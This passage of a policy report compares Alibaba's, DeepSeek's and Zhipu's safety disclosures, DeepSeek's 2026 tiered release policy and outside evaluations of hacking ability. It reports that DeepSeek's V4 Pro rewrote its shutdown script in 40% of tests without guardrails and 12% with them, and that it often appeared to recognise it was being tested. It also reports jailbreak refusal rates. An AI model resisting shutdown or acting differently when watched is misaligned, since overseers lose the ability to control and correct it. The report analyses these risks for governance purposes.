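Only questions 4 and 6 correspond to anything Alibaba promised. On question 4, Alibaba never promised to publish results, so the lack of them for Qwen3.8-Max doesn't show that it broke its pledge. Its position is weaker on question 6, because signatories did promise to tell the public about a model's limitations and risks. Alibaba could point to its general rules for Qwen, where it warns users to have a qualified professional check medical, legal and financial answers. The pledge is loose enough that this warning might satisfy it, though it contains nothing specific about Qwen3.8-Max.

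The better-documented model is also the one that needs it less, because Alibaba still controls Qwen4-Max but not the downloaded copies of Qwen3.8-Max.

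## DeepSeek's models and its 2026 risk policy

Like Alibaba, DeepSeek signed only the Alliance commitments, so it never promised to adopt a safety framework or publish test results. For almost two years it disclosed very little about severe risks. In late November 2026, an outside assessment it had paid for came out. About a week later, in early December, DeepSeek published a risk policy that goes well beyond its pledge.

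### V3 and the launch of R1

DeepSeek announced V3 on 26 December 2024, two days after the Alliance commitments came out. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of AI agents, lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown" in its entry *DeepSeek-V3*.

The V3 technical report describes in detail how DeepSeek built the model, but it contains no frontier risk evaluation. One of its scores is labeled "safety", but it measures how well a model can judge other models' answers. The limitations section covers the hardware needed to run V3 and the speed of its replies, but doesn't discuss how criminals could misuse the model.

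V3 is weak evidence of how seriously DeepSeek took its new pledge, since the company must have finished most of the work on the model before signing. R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is a better test. Its weights are open under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model with few restrictions.

The R1 paper explains how reinforcement learning taught the model to reason, and gives scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. DeepSeek mentions a training stage meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, but doesn't report how well it worked. The closest it comes to a safety result is explaining that R1 scored lower than V3 on a Chinese quiz of factual questions because safety training had made it refuse some of them. Without that training, DeepSeek says, R1 would have scored above 70%. These refusals sound more like content security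 than protection against severe harm.

### The safety supplement in *Nature*

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a long supplement, and this time DeepSeek included a safety report. The company tested R1 and several rival models on six public safety benchmarks and on its own set of questions, which covers 28 kinds of harm under four headings, such as discrimination and illegal behaviour. It also tried the questions in many languages and added jailbreaks.

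R1 did about as well as other leading models on the public benchmarks. Its main weakness was intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a copyrighted song. DeepSeek also described the protections around its hosted service, where a keyword filter flags suspicious conversations and a second model reviews them. It reported results for R1 with and without these protections.

The supplement mainly reports tests for harmful content and jailbreaks. Some questions touch on weapons or cybercrime, but the score depends on whether R1 gives an unsafe answer, so a useless bomb recipe can count the same as a working one. The supplement names a model and gives a method, results and a date, but it does not measure a frontier risk, so it meets only four of the five parts of the definition used for counting safety results.

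In the paper's ethics statement, DeepSeek's researchers warn that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They also note that people can fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections. These are the right concerns for an open-weight reasoning model, and measuring either would have been more valuable than another refusal benchmark.

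### Why the date mattered for R1

The *Nature* paper came out on 17 September 2025, 240 days after R1. By then, people had downloaded the weights millions of times, and DeepSeek had released a newer model, V3.1.

DeepSeek did not publish figures on how R1 behaves without the filters on DeepSeek's servers until September. Suppose a small company had downloaded R1 in January and built a chatbot for teenagers without adding its own filters. If it had had those figures then, it could have added a filter or chosen another model. The delay would have mattered much less to a company using R1 through DeepSeek's own service, because DeepSeek could improve the filters for all users of that service at any time.

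DeepSeek had already released R1's weights when the supplement came out, so a finding that R1 was dangerously good at designing pathogens would have come too late for DeepSeek to withhold them. Researchers can still use the supplement to check DeepSeek's methods, and anyone who continues to run R1 can act on the results.

### From V3.1 to V4

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, an experimental version of V3.2 in September, and V3.2 itself in December. V3.1 could either answer at once or reason first, and its model card gives scores for knowledge, web search, coding and mathematics. The V3.2 technical report covers reasoning and agents in much more detail. Its stated limitations include less world knowledge than the leading closed models and a need to generate more text to reach an answer of similar quality. Neither document gives results for hacking, weapons or loss of control.

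The R1 supplement can't fill this gap, because DeepSeek later made its models better at using tools, searching the web and working through long tasks.

DeepSeek also had a general page about its models, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. DeepSeek writes there that it conducts safety assessments and red-teaming, but it gives no results. It lists the misuse risks as privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The list omits hacking, weapons and loss of control, although the press had reported in 2025 on an unpublished DeepSeek evaluation of frontier risks.

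DeepSeek followed with the V4 family in April 2026 and an updated V4 Pro on 13 August, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*. As with Qwen, the evidence about the launch documents is indirect, but by mid-September DeepSeek had presumably published less about V4's dangerous capabilities than Zhipu had about GLM-5.3's.

### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

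Concordia AI's assessment of the August model appeared about 15 weeks after the release. It was the first detailed frontier risk evaluation that DeepSeek had helped bring about for one of its models. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

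In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight model and the best closed one. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In the loss-of-control tests, it had limited ability to copy or improve itself, but it rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails (filters and other protections outside the model) and in 12% with them.

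V4 Pro might behave better or worse in real use than the shutdown result suggests, because the testers often saw signs that it recognised it was being tested, including on the shutdown benchmark. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported a month earlier that a DeepSeek model could disable software intended to shut it down.

The gap between 40% and 12% illustrates why an open-weight developer should test a model in both conditions. Customers of DeepSeek's service get something close to the 12% model, while people who download the weights get the 40% model. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August version was much safer than the April one, but that skilled attackers could get around the safeguards behind this improvement.

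### The policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek published its 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* in the Transparency Center on its website. DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" to mean roughly what others call frontier risk. The document summarizes an internal framework, which may contain more.

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, 赵 (2026) reports for the Beijing News that the policy defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Examples include a model that copies itself, deceives people, seeks power, resists changes to its goals or builds other AI systems on its own.

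For each risk, DeepSeek will ask three questions:

- What is the model able to do?
- Does it tend to do it?
- Can the available protections bring the risk down to an acceptable level?

The second question is a sensible addition. Liu explains that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. The distinction matters most for loss of control, because a model that escapes its developer has to act on its own, whereas a criminal can supply the bad intentions for a cyberattack.

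The evaluators then combine the test results into an estimate of each danger. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, they record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and what the release would add to the risk both on its own and cumulatively.

### Two routes, two decisions

DeepSeek will assess the hosted service and the downloadable weights separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that each needs its own approval, so DeepSeek could offer a model on its website and never release the weights. Separate approvals are more flexible than a single decision to launch or cancel. They also reduce the revenue DeepSeek loses by being cautious, because it can still earn money from a model whose weights it considers too dangerous to release.

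DeepSeek has to test every model it plans to release as open weights for all four risks, without the protections that run on its servers. This addresses the problem that those protections aren't included with the weights.

The test is still milder than a determined attack, because switching off the server's filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. A stricter test would use a copy of the model with the refusals removed, or one fine-tuned for dangerous tasks, as in the tests Zhipu claimed to run.

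DeepSeek's safeguards for its model weights are careful filtering of training data, safety training, licence terms that cover the harms in the policy, and monitoring of public reports after release. Filtering probably gives the most protection against a determined attacker, and licence terms the least.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek gives each model a tier for each of the four risks, so a model could be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine its tiers. Rating each risk separately is a good choice, because a model with mediocre average scores can still be the best in the world at one dangerous task.

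Two comparisons determine the tier, one with the strongest open-weight model available and the other with the leading frontier models, which companies offer through controlled services.

| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, protections, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
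| L3 | Level with or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers intolerable, and the safety margin is the distance between the model's remaining risk and that line. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes protections that still work after release. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable at any tier, it won't go ahead with the release. It could then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网.

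DeepSeek's new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that outside experts may join when necessary. Some members presumably want the model released on time. DeepSeek has tried to limit this conflict of interest by keeping the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases, but the committee, which makes the final decision, seems to include both. A permanent outside member with a vote would make it more independent.

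### How a model can change tier without changing

The tiers move whenever competitors release something better. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 60 out of 100 on a hacking test, and considers releasing its weights in January or in July. All the scores and limits here are invented:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model | 60 | 60 |
| Strongest open-weight model | 55 | 70 |
| Strongest frontier model | 80 | 90 |
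| DeepSeek's tier | L2 | L1 |
| Compared with a fixed threshold of 50 | Above | Above |
| Compared with a red line at 65 | Below | Below |

In January, the model beats every other open-weight model, so DeepSeek needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. By July, a competitor has released a model that scores 70, so DeepSeek's model is now L1 and the company can publish the weights under its standard procedure. DeepSeek hasn't made the model any safer, and someone who downloads it in July gets as much help with hacking as they would have in January.

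The threshold for the top tier also changes. A model that scored 82 would be L3 in January but L2 in July, so DeepSeek would no longer need to show a safety margin before releasing the weights.

### The case for moving tiers

There is a good reason to compare a model with what is already available. In January, releasing a model that scores 60 would have given hackers something new. In July, they can already download the model that scores 70, so the same release gives them little. If DeepSeek held it back, hackers would lose almost nothing, while hospitals and researchers would lose a model they could run on their own computers.

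Tiers set by comparison with current models also avoid some guesswork. Nobody knows exactly which benchmark score makes a model dangerous, and a number that a company picks in 2026 may be far too low or far too high in 2028. These tiers stay relevant without constant revision.

Comparisons of this kind track total danger less well. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so a dangerous model doesn't become acceptable just because others have caught up. Under DeepSeek's tiers, the baseline rises with every stronger release, so the company could give its lightest review to a model that would have caused alarm two years earlier.

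This is a practical concern because a model like V4 Pro can be L1 for biology and still know more than many people who work with dangerous organisms. DeepSeek hasn't announced a tier for V4 Pro, but Concordia AI's results put it below the strongest open-weight model in every area, which suggests L1 throughout. Yet the same assessment found that it exceeds human baselines on some biological benchmarks and may make laboratory experiments easier to troubleshoot.

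The tiers would not drift upwards automatically if every developer followed the same policy. L1 releases could never raise the baseline, because each would be weaker than the current leader. Only an L2 or L3 release could raise it, after a stricter review. But the policy is strictest when DeepSeek itself is in the lead. Its competitors don't have to follow its rules, so a careless one could loosen the requirements on DeepSeek by releasing a very dangerous model.

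Criminals may also prefer a weaker model if it refuses less, costs less to run or works on a smaller computer. DeepSeek's estimate of cumulative risk could account for this if the evaluators apply it properly to L1 models.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek will compare models by capability or by risk. Liu describes L1 models as less capable than the strongest open-weight model, while 程 describes them as less risky. The two measures could give different results. V4 Pro is less capable than its best rivals, but Concordia AI warns that a model with lower dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky in use, especially if attackers can easily get past its safeguards. If DeepSeek compares only capabilities, a model with very weak refusals could still be L1.

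### Whether the red lines fix the problem

Red lines should be more stable than tiers. In the invented example, the model stays below the red line of 65 in both months because the line doesn't depend on competitors' releases. A real red line would probably be a description rather than a score, such as being able to break into a well-defended hospital network without human help. Whether a given model meets that description should not change between January and July.

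However, only models at L2 or above need the red-line analysis. Suppose DeepSeek has a different model in July that scores 68. It is past the red line of 65, but the strongest open-weight model scores 70, so DeepSeek's is L1 and is exempt. The rule against releases with unacceptable risk would still apply, and a careful evaluator would probably notice a model that could shut down a hospital. But it would be safer to check every model against the red lines, particularly when a competitor's model may already have crossed one.

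Outsiders will also find it hard to tell where the red lines are. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek refers to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, for its categories of red line. A panel of experts can notice a danger that a benchmark misses, but two panels could disagree about the margin when looking at the same results, and a company under commercial pressure could gradually judge itself more leniently.

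Concordia AI helped write the framework that DeepSeek uses, and DeepSeek has also paid it to test a model. These ties don't make its findings unreliable, and the shutdown result was unfavorable to DeepSeek. Still, a second evaluator with a different view of the risks would be a useful check.

### What DeepSeek will publish

The most important change for readers is that DeepSeek promises a model card for every release of a general-purpose model. It says it will publish the cards for open-weight models at the same time as the models, which would prevent another 240-day wait if it keeps the promise.

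Each card will cover the usual facts about the model, its data, its intended uses and its known limitations. It will also state that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy. This statement must include the risk areas covered, a summary of the results (including any outside tests), the main conclusions and the reasons for the release.

A summary with a conclusion could be very informative or almost empty. DeepSeek might write that V5 completed 31 of 80 hacking tasks without guardrails, compared with 44 for the strongest open-weight model, and was therefore L1 for cyberattacks. Or it might write that it had tested the model for all four risks and found them acceptable. Only the first would count as a published frontier risk evaluation, and only if DeepSeek explained the method.

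DeepSeek's older page describes comprehensive technical reports for each model, while the 2026 risk policy provides for them only where appropriate, which is a little weaker. A good model card might make up for this, but specialists usually find the detail they need to check a test in the technical report.

DeepSeek will document the safety margin for L3 models internally but has not promised to publish its full analysis. The public will therefore have the least evidence about the most dangerous weights that DeepSeek releases. Some secrecy is reasonable, but publishing a short description of the red line and a rough indication of the margin would carry little risk.

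It is less clear whether a card must state the model's tier. 程's list of minimum contents doesn't mention it, but DeepSeek could hardly explain its reasons for a release properly without it. Publishing the tier for each risk would take the company very little effort. It should also name the models it used for comparison and the date, because an L1 rating from January may mean something quite different from one in July.

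### DeepSeek on the checklist

The last column shows what the policy requires of future releases, on the assumption that DeepSeek follows it.

| Question | R1 (January 2025) | V4 Pro 0813 (August 2026) | Future releases under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework? | None found | None found at launch | Yes, published as a summary |
| 2. Thresholds? | None found | None found at launch | Moving tiers, and red lines without fixed numbers |
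| 3. Promise to withhold a model? | None found | None found at launch | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| 4. Safety testing before release? | Safety training, but no test results at launch | Testing mentioned in general terms on DeepSeek's website | Required, with a summary in the model card |
| 5. Frontier risk evaluation? | No | Yes, by Concordia AI, about 15 weeks after release | A summary of results required at release |
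| 6. Capabilities, limitations and risks? | Capabilities in detail, little on severe risks | Severe risks covered in Concordia AI's later assessment | Required, including the risk areas tested |
| 7. Role of outsiders in checking the company's work? | Not explained | A commissioned assessment that DeepSeek could not veto | Outside experts when necessary, and a summary of any outside tests |

As with Alibaba, only questions 4 and 6 correspond to anything in DeepSeek's pledge.

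The policy is voluntary, and DeepSeek can presumably revise it. Liu doubts whether AI companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. On 5 December 2026 the policy was two days old, so DeepSeek had had little time to apply it to a new model. The hardest case would be an L3 model that customers badly want to download, where the committee has to decide whether the margin is wide enough.

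## Testing reported outside the model documents

Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek could reply that model cards and technical reports are the wrong place to look for their safety work. The Alliance commitments require companies to test their models but not to publish the results, and they let companies warn the public about risks outside model documentation. A company could test a model thoroughly, register its chatbot with the regulator, explain its safety management to CAICT and report an alarming result directly to the government without mentioning any of this in the model card.

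A Chinese developer might also have commercial reasons not to publish its safety test results. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, a DIGITIMES Asia article by Chang and Hsiao, cites Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange. Sun says American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising, while Chinese companies tend to keep quiet because a model with known risks has trouble winning over regulators and investors. If she is right, the lack of a published result is weak evidence that a company didn't run the test.

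This is a reasonable defence, but it lumps together several activities, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

### The July 2025 disclosures

The best-documented activity is the reporting that CAICT organised. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, eighteen companies disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the six Alliance commitments. The 43 practices on CAICT's website cover how companies organise their safety teams, manage risks, set baselines, conduct red-teaming and respond to emergencies.

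DeepSeek was probably one of the eighteen companies that filed an account. A reader commenting on Elmgren and colleagues' article wrote that DeepSeek and other major companies had taken part, and the numbers make this plausible. Twenty-two companies had signed by then, including five newcomers, so at least 13 of the original 17 signatories must have filed. The same reasoning applies to Alibaba and Zhipu, but it doesn't prove that any of the three filed.

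It is much harder to find out what each company told CAICT, because the published summaries are very general. A hospital choosing between a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model would learn little from them.

CAICT is slightly more specific about Alibaba elsewhere in its report, which Alibaba helped to prepare. It says Alibaba has an organisation for AI safety governance and manages risks throughout a product's life, with compliance rules on personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also credits Alibaba with two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team and one in the company's security team. These accounts are decent evidence that Alibaba kept its promise to set up specialist teams, but they don't show what those teams found.

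For Zhipu and DeepSeek, the most specific information comes from a different official source. In 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, ran a campaign against abuses of AI and named some companies that had taken useful steps. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reproduces the list:

- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints.
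- Zhipu built a model to review content in several media.
- DeepSeek added checks for anomalies when it collects and prepares data.
- MiniMax identified and blocked people who were using AI to write viruses and phishing software.

Only MiniMax's step clearly concerns a frontier risk, and that step is a safeguard rather than an evaluation. Alibaba's and Zhipu's steps look like content security measures, and DeepSeek's probably helps protect against data poisoning.

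Neither CAICT nor Concordia AI mentions a frontier risk evaluation among the 43 practices. The closest items are general red-teaming methods, not published evaluations. No one had systematically checked the companies' accounts of their practices. CAICT writes that future testing, including work with third parties, could help ensure that the disclosures are true and the measures effective.

### Whether DeepSeek missed a second round

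The dispute over whether DeepSeek skipped a second round of signing is about the revised Alliance commitments, which came out the same month. Elmgren and colleagues treated them as a new round, while the reader called them a work plan for future tasks.

Neither description fits the text very well. The full version on Secrss has seven commitments and a preamble in which its sponsors promise to treat them as a code of conduct and accept public oversight. It lacks the tasks and dates that a work plan would normally contain. The reader may have been thinking of CAICT's accompanying announcement, in which CAICT said it would next work with signatories on disclosure and test verification.

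The text lists no company signatories. The members of CnAISDA issued it in their own name, and CAICT's president presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu apparently had nothing to sign that day.

Concordia AI reports that the five newcomers on CAICT's website joined the original seventeen signatories, which included DeepSeek. Their addition may have caused the confusion by making it look as if a new group had signed a new text. In January 2026, CAICT counted all 22 companies as signatories of the December 2024 commitments and described the July text separately. The documents therefore do not show whether DeepSeek refused or accepted the new wording.

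The dispute has limited bearing on this comparison. The first five commitments did not change. The revised sixth is to do more assessment of how people could abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios", which is closer to a frontier risk evaluation than anything in the original. But it doesn't define those scenarios or require companies to publish the assessments. If DeepSeek deliberately stayed away, it avoided a vague promise to assess risks, but that promise would not have required it to disclose the results.

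The Alliance later organised a separate pledge on the safety of AI agents, which thirteen companies signed in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### CAICT's own tests

CAICT has also tested Chinese models itself, and one set of tests comes close to a frontier risk evaluation. In July 2025, it tested 15 open-weight coding models (nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek), and it published the full results that November. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, later acknowledged that he had missed these tests when he judged that CAICT's benchmark was narrowing.

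The testers checked whether the models would write malicious code, rewrite existing code for a harmful purpose or make mistakes when explaining code. The test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages and uses 13 attack methods, such as prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

The results, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises, were not reassuring:

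- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- They resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously 53.7% of the time.

CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

These tests have a named risk, a method, results and a date, and they measure whether the code works, which a simple refusal test would not. They mostly omit the names of the models, so someone who has downloaded a GLM model can't tell whether it was one of the two high-risk ones.

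Eleven of the fifteen models were at medium or high risk. Only six of the fifteen came from Zhipu or DeepSeek, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been at medium or high risk. The totals don't establish a minimum for either of the other two companies, because the four safer models could have included all of DeepSeek's or all of Zhipu's, though not both.

CAICT's tests also don't show that the developers kept their promises to test their models, because CAICT could download the models and test them without any help. Alibaba could claim some credit if it had commissioned the tests or published its models' ratings.

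CAICT has published at least one result for a named model. Working with Ant Group, it tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It reasonably described this as a new type of "content security risk", but the result doesn't show whether R1 could help an attacker.

Most of CAICT's benchmark has a similar emphasis. In its January 2026 report, CAICT presented the benchmark as a way to test content security, and pointed to METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry group, for work on dangerous capability levels. A new version has five parts, one called "frontier". In the November report, CAICT ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term. It did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president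 had publicly warned about them a few months earlier.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the Alliance pledge as an example of an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. The coding tests show that the warning against assuming convergence can be overstated, since CAICT is clearly worried about cyberattacks.

### DeepSeek's reported private evaluation

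In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. The report is the most direct support for the idea that the companies do serious testing but don't publish it.

The evidence is thin, however. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Chang and Hsiao, who retold the story for DIGITIMES Asia, say that details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable. Attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. Chang and Hsiao describe the evaluation as covering risks to "public safety and social stability", which could mean pathogens and cyberattacks but could also include political unrest.

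The story is still plausible. DeepSeek had people who could test models, as its safety supplement in *Nature* showed that same month, and it published a policy on frontier risks in December 2026. Companies usually try some of the tests before writing such a policy. But the story gives no method or result, and it doesn't specify how extensive the testing was or whether DeepSeek tested R1, V3.1 or a model it had not yet released.

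If the story is true, it only partly helps DeepSeek, because the China AI Industry Alliance text that the company signed includes a promise to "share research findings with the public transparently". DeepSeek could argue that an internal safety check isn't research. That would be fair for a routine pre-release test, but less convincing if the company had discovered something new, such as a way its agents could escape human control.

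Sun's explanation for such secrecy works less well for risks that help sales, such as the hacking ability Zhipu advertised in GLM-5.3.

### What the state requires before release

The companies could also argue that the government already checks their models. A company must complete a safety assessment and file its service with the authorities before offering generative AI to the public in China. By the end of August 2025, 538 services had completed this filing and another 263 applications or functions had completed a simpler registration, according to *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), a Chinese report on generative AI use. Companies must also label their models' output.

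The CAC and its local offices enforce these rules. In the first stage of the 2026 campaign, they took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents. Their targets included failure to file a model, weak content filters, data poisoning and missing labels. They also removed more than six million pieces of illegal material and took down nine open-source datasets.

Filing is mandatory, but it is a poor substitute for a frontier risk evaluation. The rules focus on content and are designed for services, and a person who downloads weights from Hugging Face isn't using a service. DeepSeek's single entry in the official registry also doesn't show that anyone assessed a particular version.

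The government's guidance has moved further than its filing rules. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article, traces the change through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts write under the CAC's guidance. The first version, in September 2024, already mentioned AI that copies itself and seeks power. Version 2.0 added the principle of "preventing loss of control" a year later. That version also covered the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

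Version 3.0, from September 2026, would give a developer a good list of things to test, including deception and escape. Without mandatory thresholds, though, a company that found its model deceiving testers could still decide for itself what to do.

The government has been more specific about agents. Its May 2026 guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. These precautions are useful once an agent is running, but they do not require a developer to measure, before release, how often its agent resists a shutdown.

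The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is also planning a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that one of the ministry's research centres invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark in July 2026. It is meant to cover 31 risks and six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will look for hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks.

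None of the six areas is obviously about hacking, weapons or loss of control. The finished benchmark may be broader than it appears from the notice, since jailbreak tests could include requests for malware and "value alignment" might cover some forms of deception. As announced, though, it would mostly standardise tests that Chinese companies already run.

No Chinese body clearly has the job of filling the gap either. Asia Society considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator, but found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. This makes it risky for developers to rely on the state to manage severe risks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for doing so, describing full deference to government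 guidance as "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

### Testing, telling a government and telling the public

A developer that says it has "done the safety work" may mean that it tested a model, that it told the authorities or that it told the public. Each of these has its own value and counts towards different parts of the pledges:

| What the company does | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
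|---|---|---|
| Tests a model for severe risks before release | Clause I, and part of clause II if it compares the result with a threshold | The testing clause, if it includes red-teaming |
| Tells its government the results | The part of clause VII on sharing details with trusted actors | No clause on test results |
| Tells the public about the results | The main promise in clause VII, and the promise to report capabilities and limitations | Part of the transparency clause, and the research clause if the results are research findings |

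Testing is the most important of the three for safety, because a company can't fix or withhold a dangerous model if it doesn't know the model is dangerous. Tests can count towards the pledges even if the company publishes nothing about them. DeepSeek's private evaluation would count towards the Alliance's testing clause if it took place before a release and involved red-teaming. The fine-tuning tests Zhipu described to the Future of Life Institute would count towards clause I of the Seoul commitments if Zhipu ran them.

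Reporting test results to a government can add a second check, since officials could ask for better safeguards or stop a release. They can also receive details that would be dangerous to publish. Zhipu's policy of notifying regulators about unacceptable risks would fit the Seoul text on trusted actors well, and CAICT might also qualify as a trusted actor because it belongs to a ministry. But a filing about banned content wouldn't count as sharing a frontier risk result, even if a trusted actor received it.

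Companies can also warn each other. Signatories in Seoul agreed to "work toward" sharing information, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement linked to the Frontier Model Forum that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. For Zhipu, it lists a working group with Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance that sets security and data-sharing norms for agents. This cooperation is useful, but setting norms does not necessarily mean that companies will tell competitors when a model can write working malware.

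Private reporting does the least for people who don't receive the reports. Suppose Zhipu finds that a GLM model is very good at breaking into hospital computers and tells only the Chinese government. Officials can then protect Chinese hospitals, but a hospital in Brazil gets no warning, even though an attacker there can download the same weights. This is a strong reason to treat publication as a separate duty for open-weight developers, even where the exceptions in clause VII let them leave out the details.

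For Alibaba and DeepSeek, the duty to inform the public comes only from the Alliance commitments and is much looser. The 43 practices on CAICT's website can count towards the promise to disclose governance measures, though a company's claim would be stronger if readers could see which practices were its own. Neither these practices nor CAICT's anonymous ratings help with the promise to describe a particular model's limitations and risks. The ratings show that two out of fifteen models are high-risk, but users can't tell whether the model they installed is one of the two.

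Companies that don't want to put safety results in model cards can publish them elsewhere. Zhipu answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. All three received an F for risk assessment. The grade was based on public material and any survey answers, so undisclosed tests couldn't improve it. If one of these companies has a good CAICT rating for a current model, it could publish the rating, the date and the test method in a few lines on its website.

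## What outside testers found

Outsiders can test a model whose weights are public, even if its developer keeps its own safety results private. Several organisations have tested the GLM and DeepSeek models for hacking ability and published the results. Comparing these results with the developer's own disclosures about the same model helps show whether the developer left out anything important. Zhipu's figures on GLM-5.3's hacking ability were about right, but it had not disclosed how easily the model's safeguards fail.

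The testers have interests of their own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US government, which treats China as a rival in AI. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's cheaper open ones. Irregular, an AI security firm, and Neo Research, a Singapore lab that evaluates AI safety, presumably get more work when people worry about dangerous models. The British and Japanese institutes are somewhat more detached, though both belong to US allies.

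Agreement between testers is more informative than any single result, but Zhipu and Anthropic both benefit if GLM-5.3 looks good at hacking. Zhipu benefits because it sells to security companies, and Anthropic benefits because a high score supports the case for keeping weights closed.

### GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Zhipu had reported no benchmark results on hacking, safeguards or the security of agents.

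CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, as an attacker could. One of its hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw, for results ranging from crashing the program to making it run any code.

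GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the points, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the same finding on 70 of the institute's own tasks.

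In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without an openly malicious reason.

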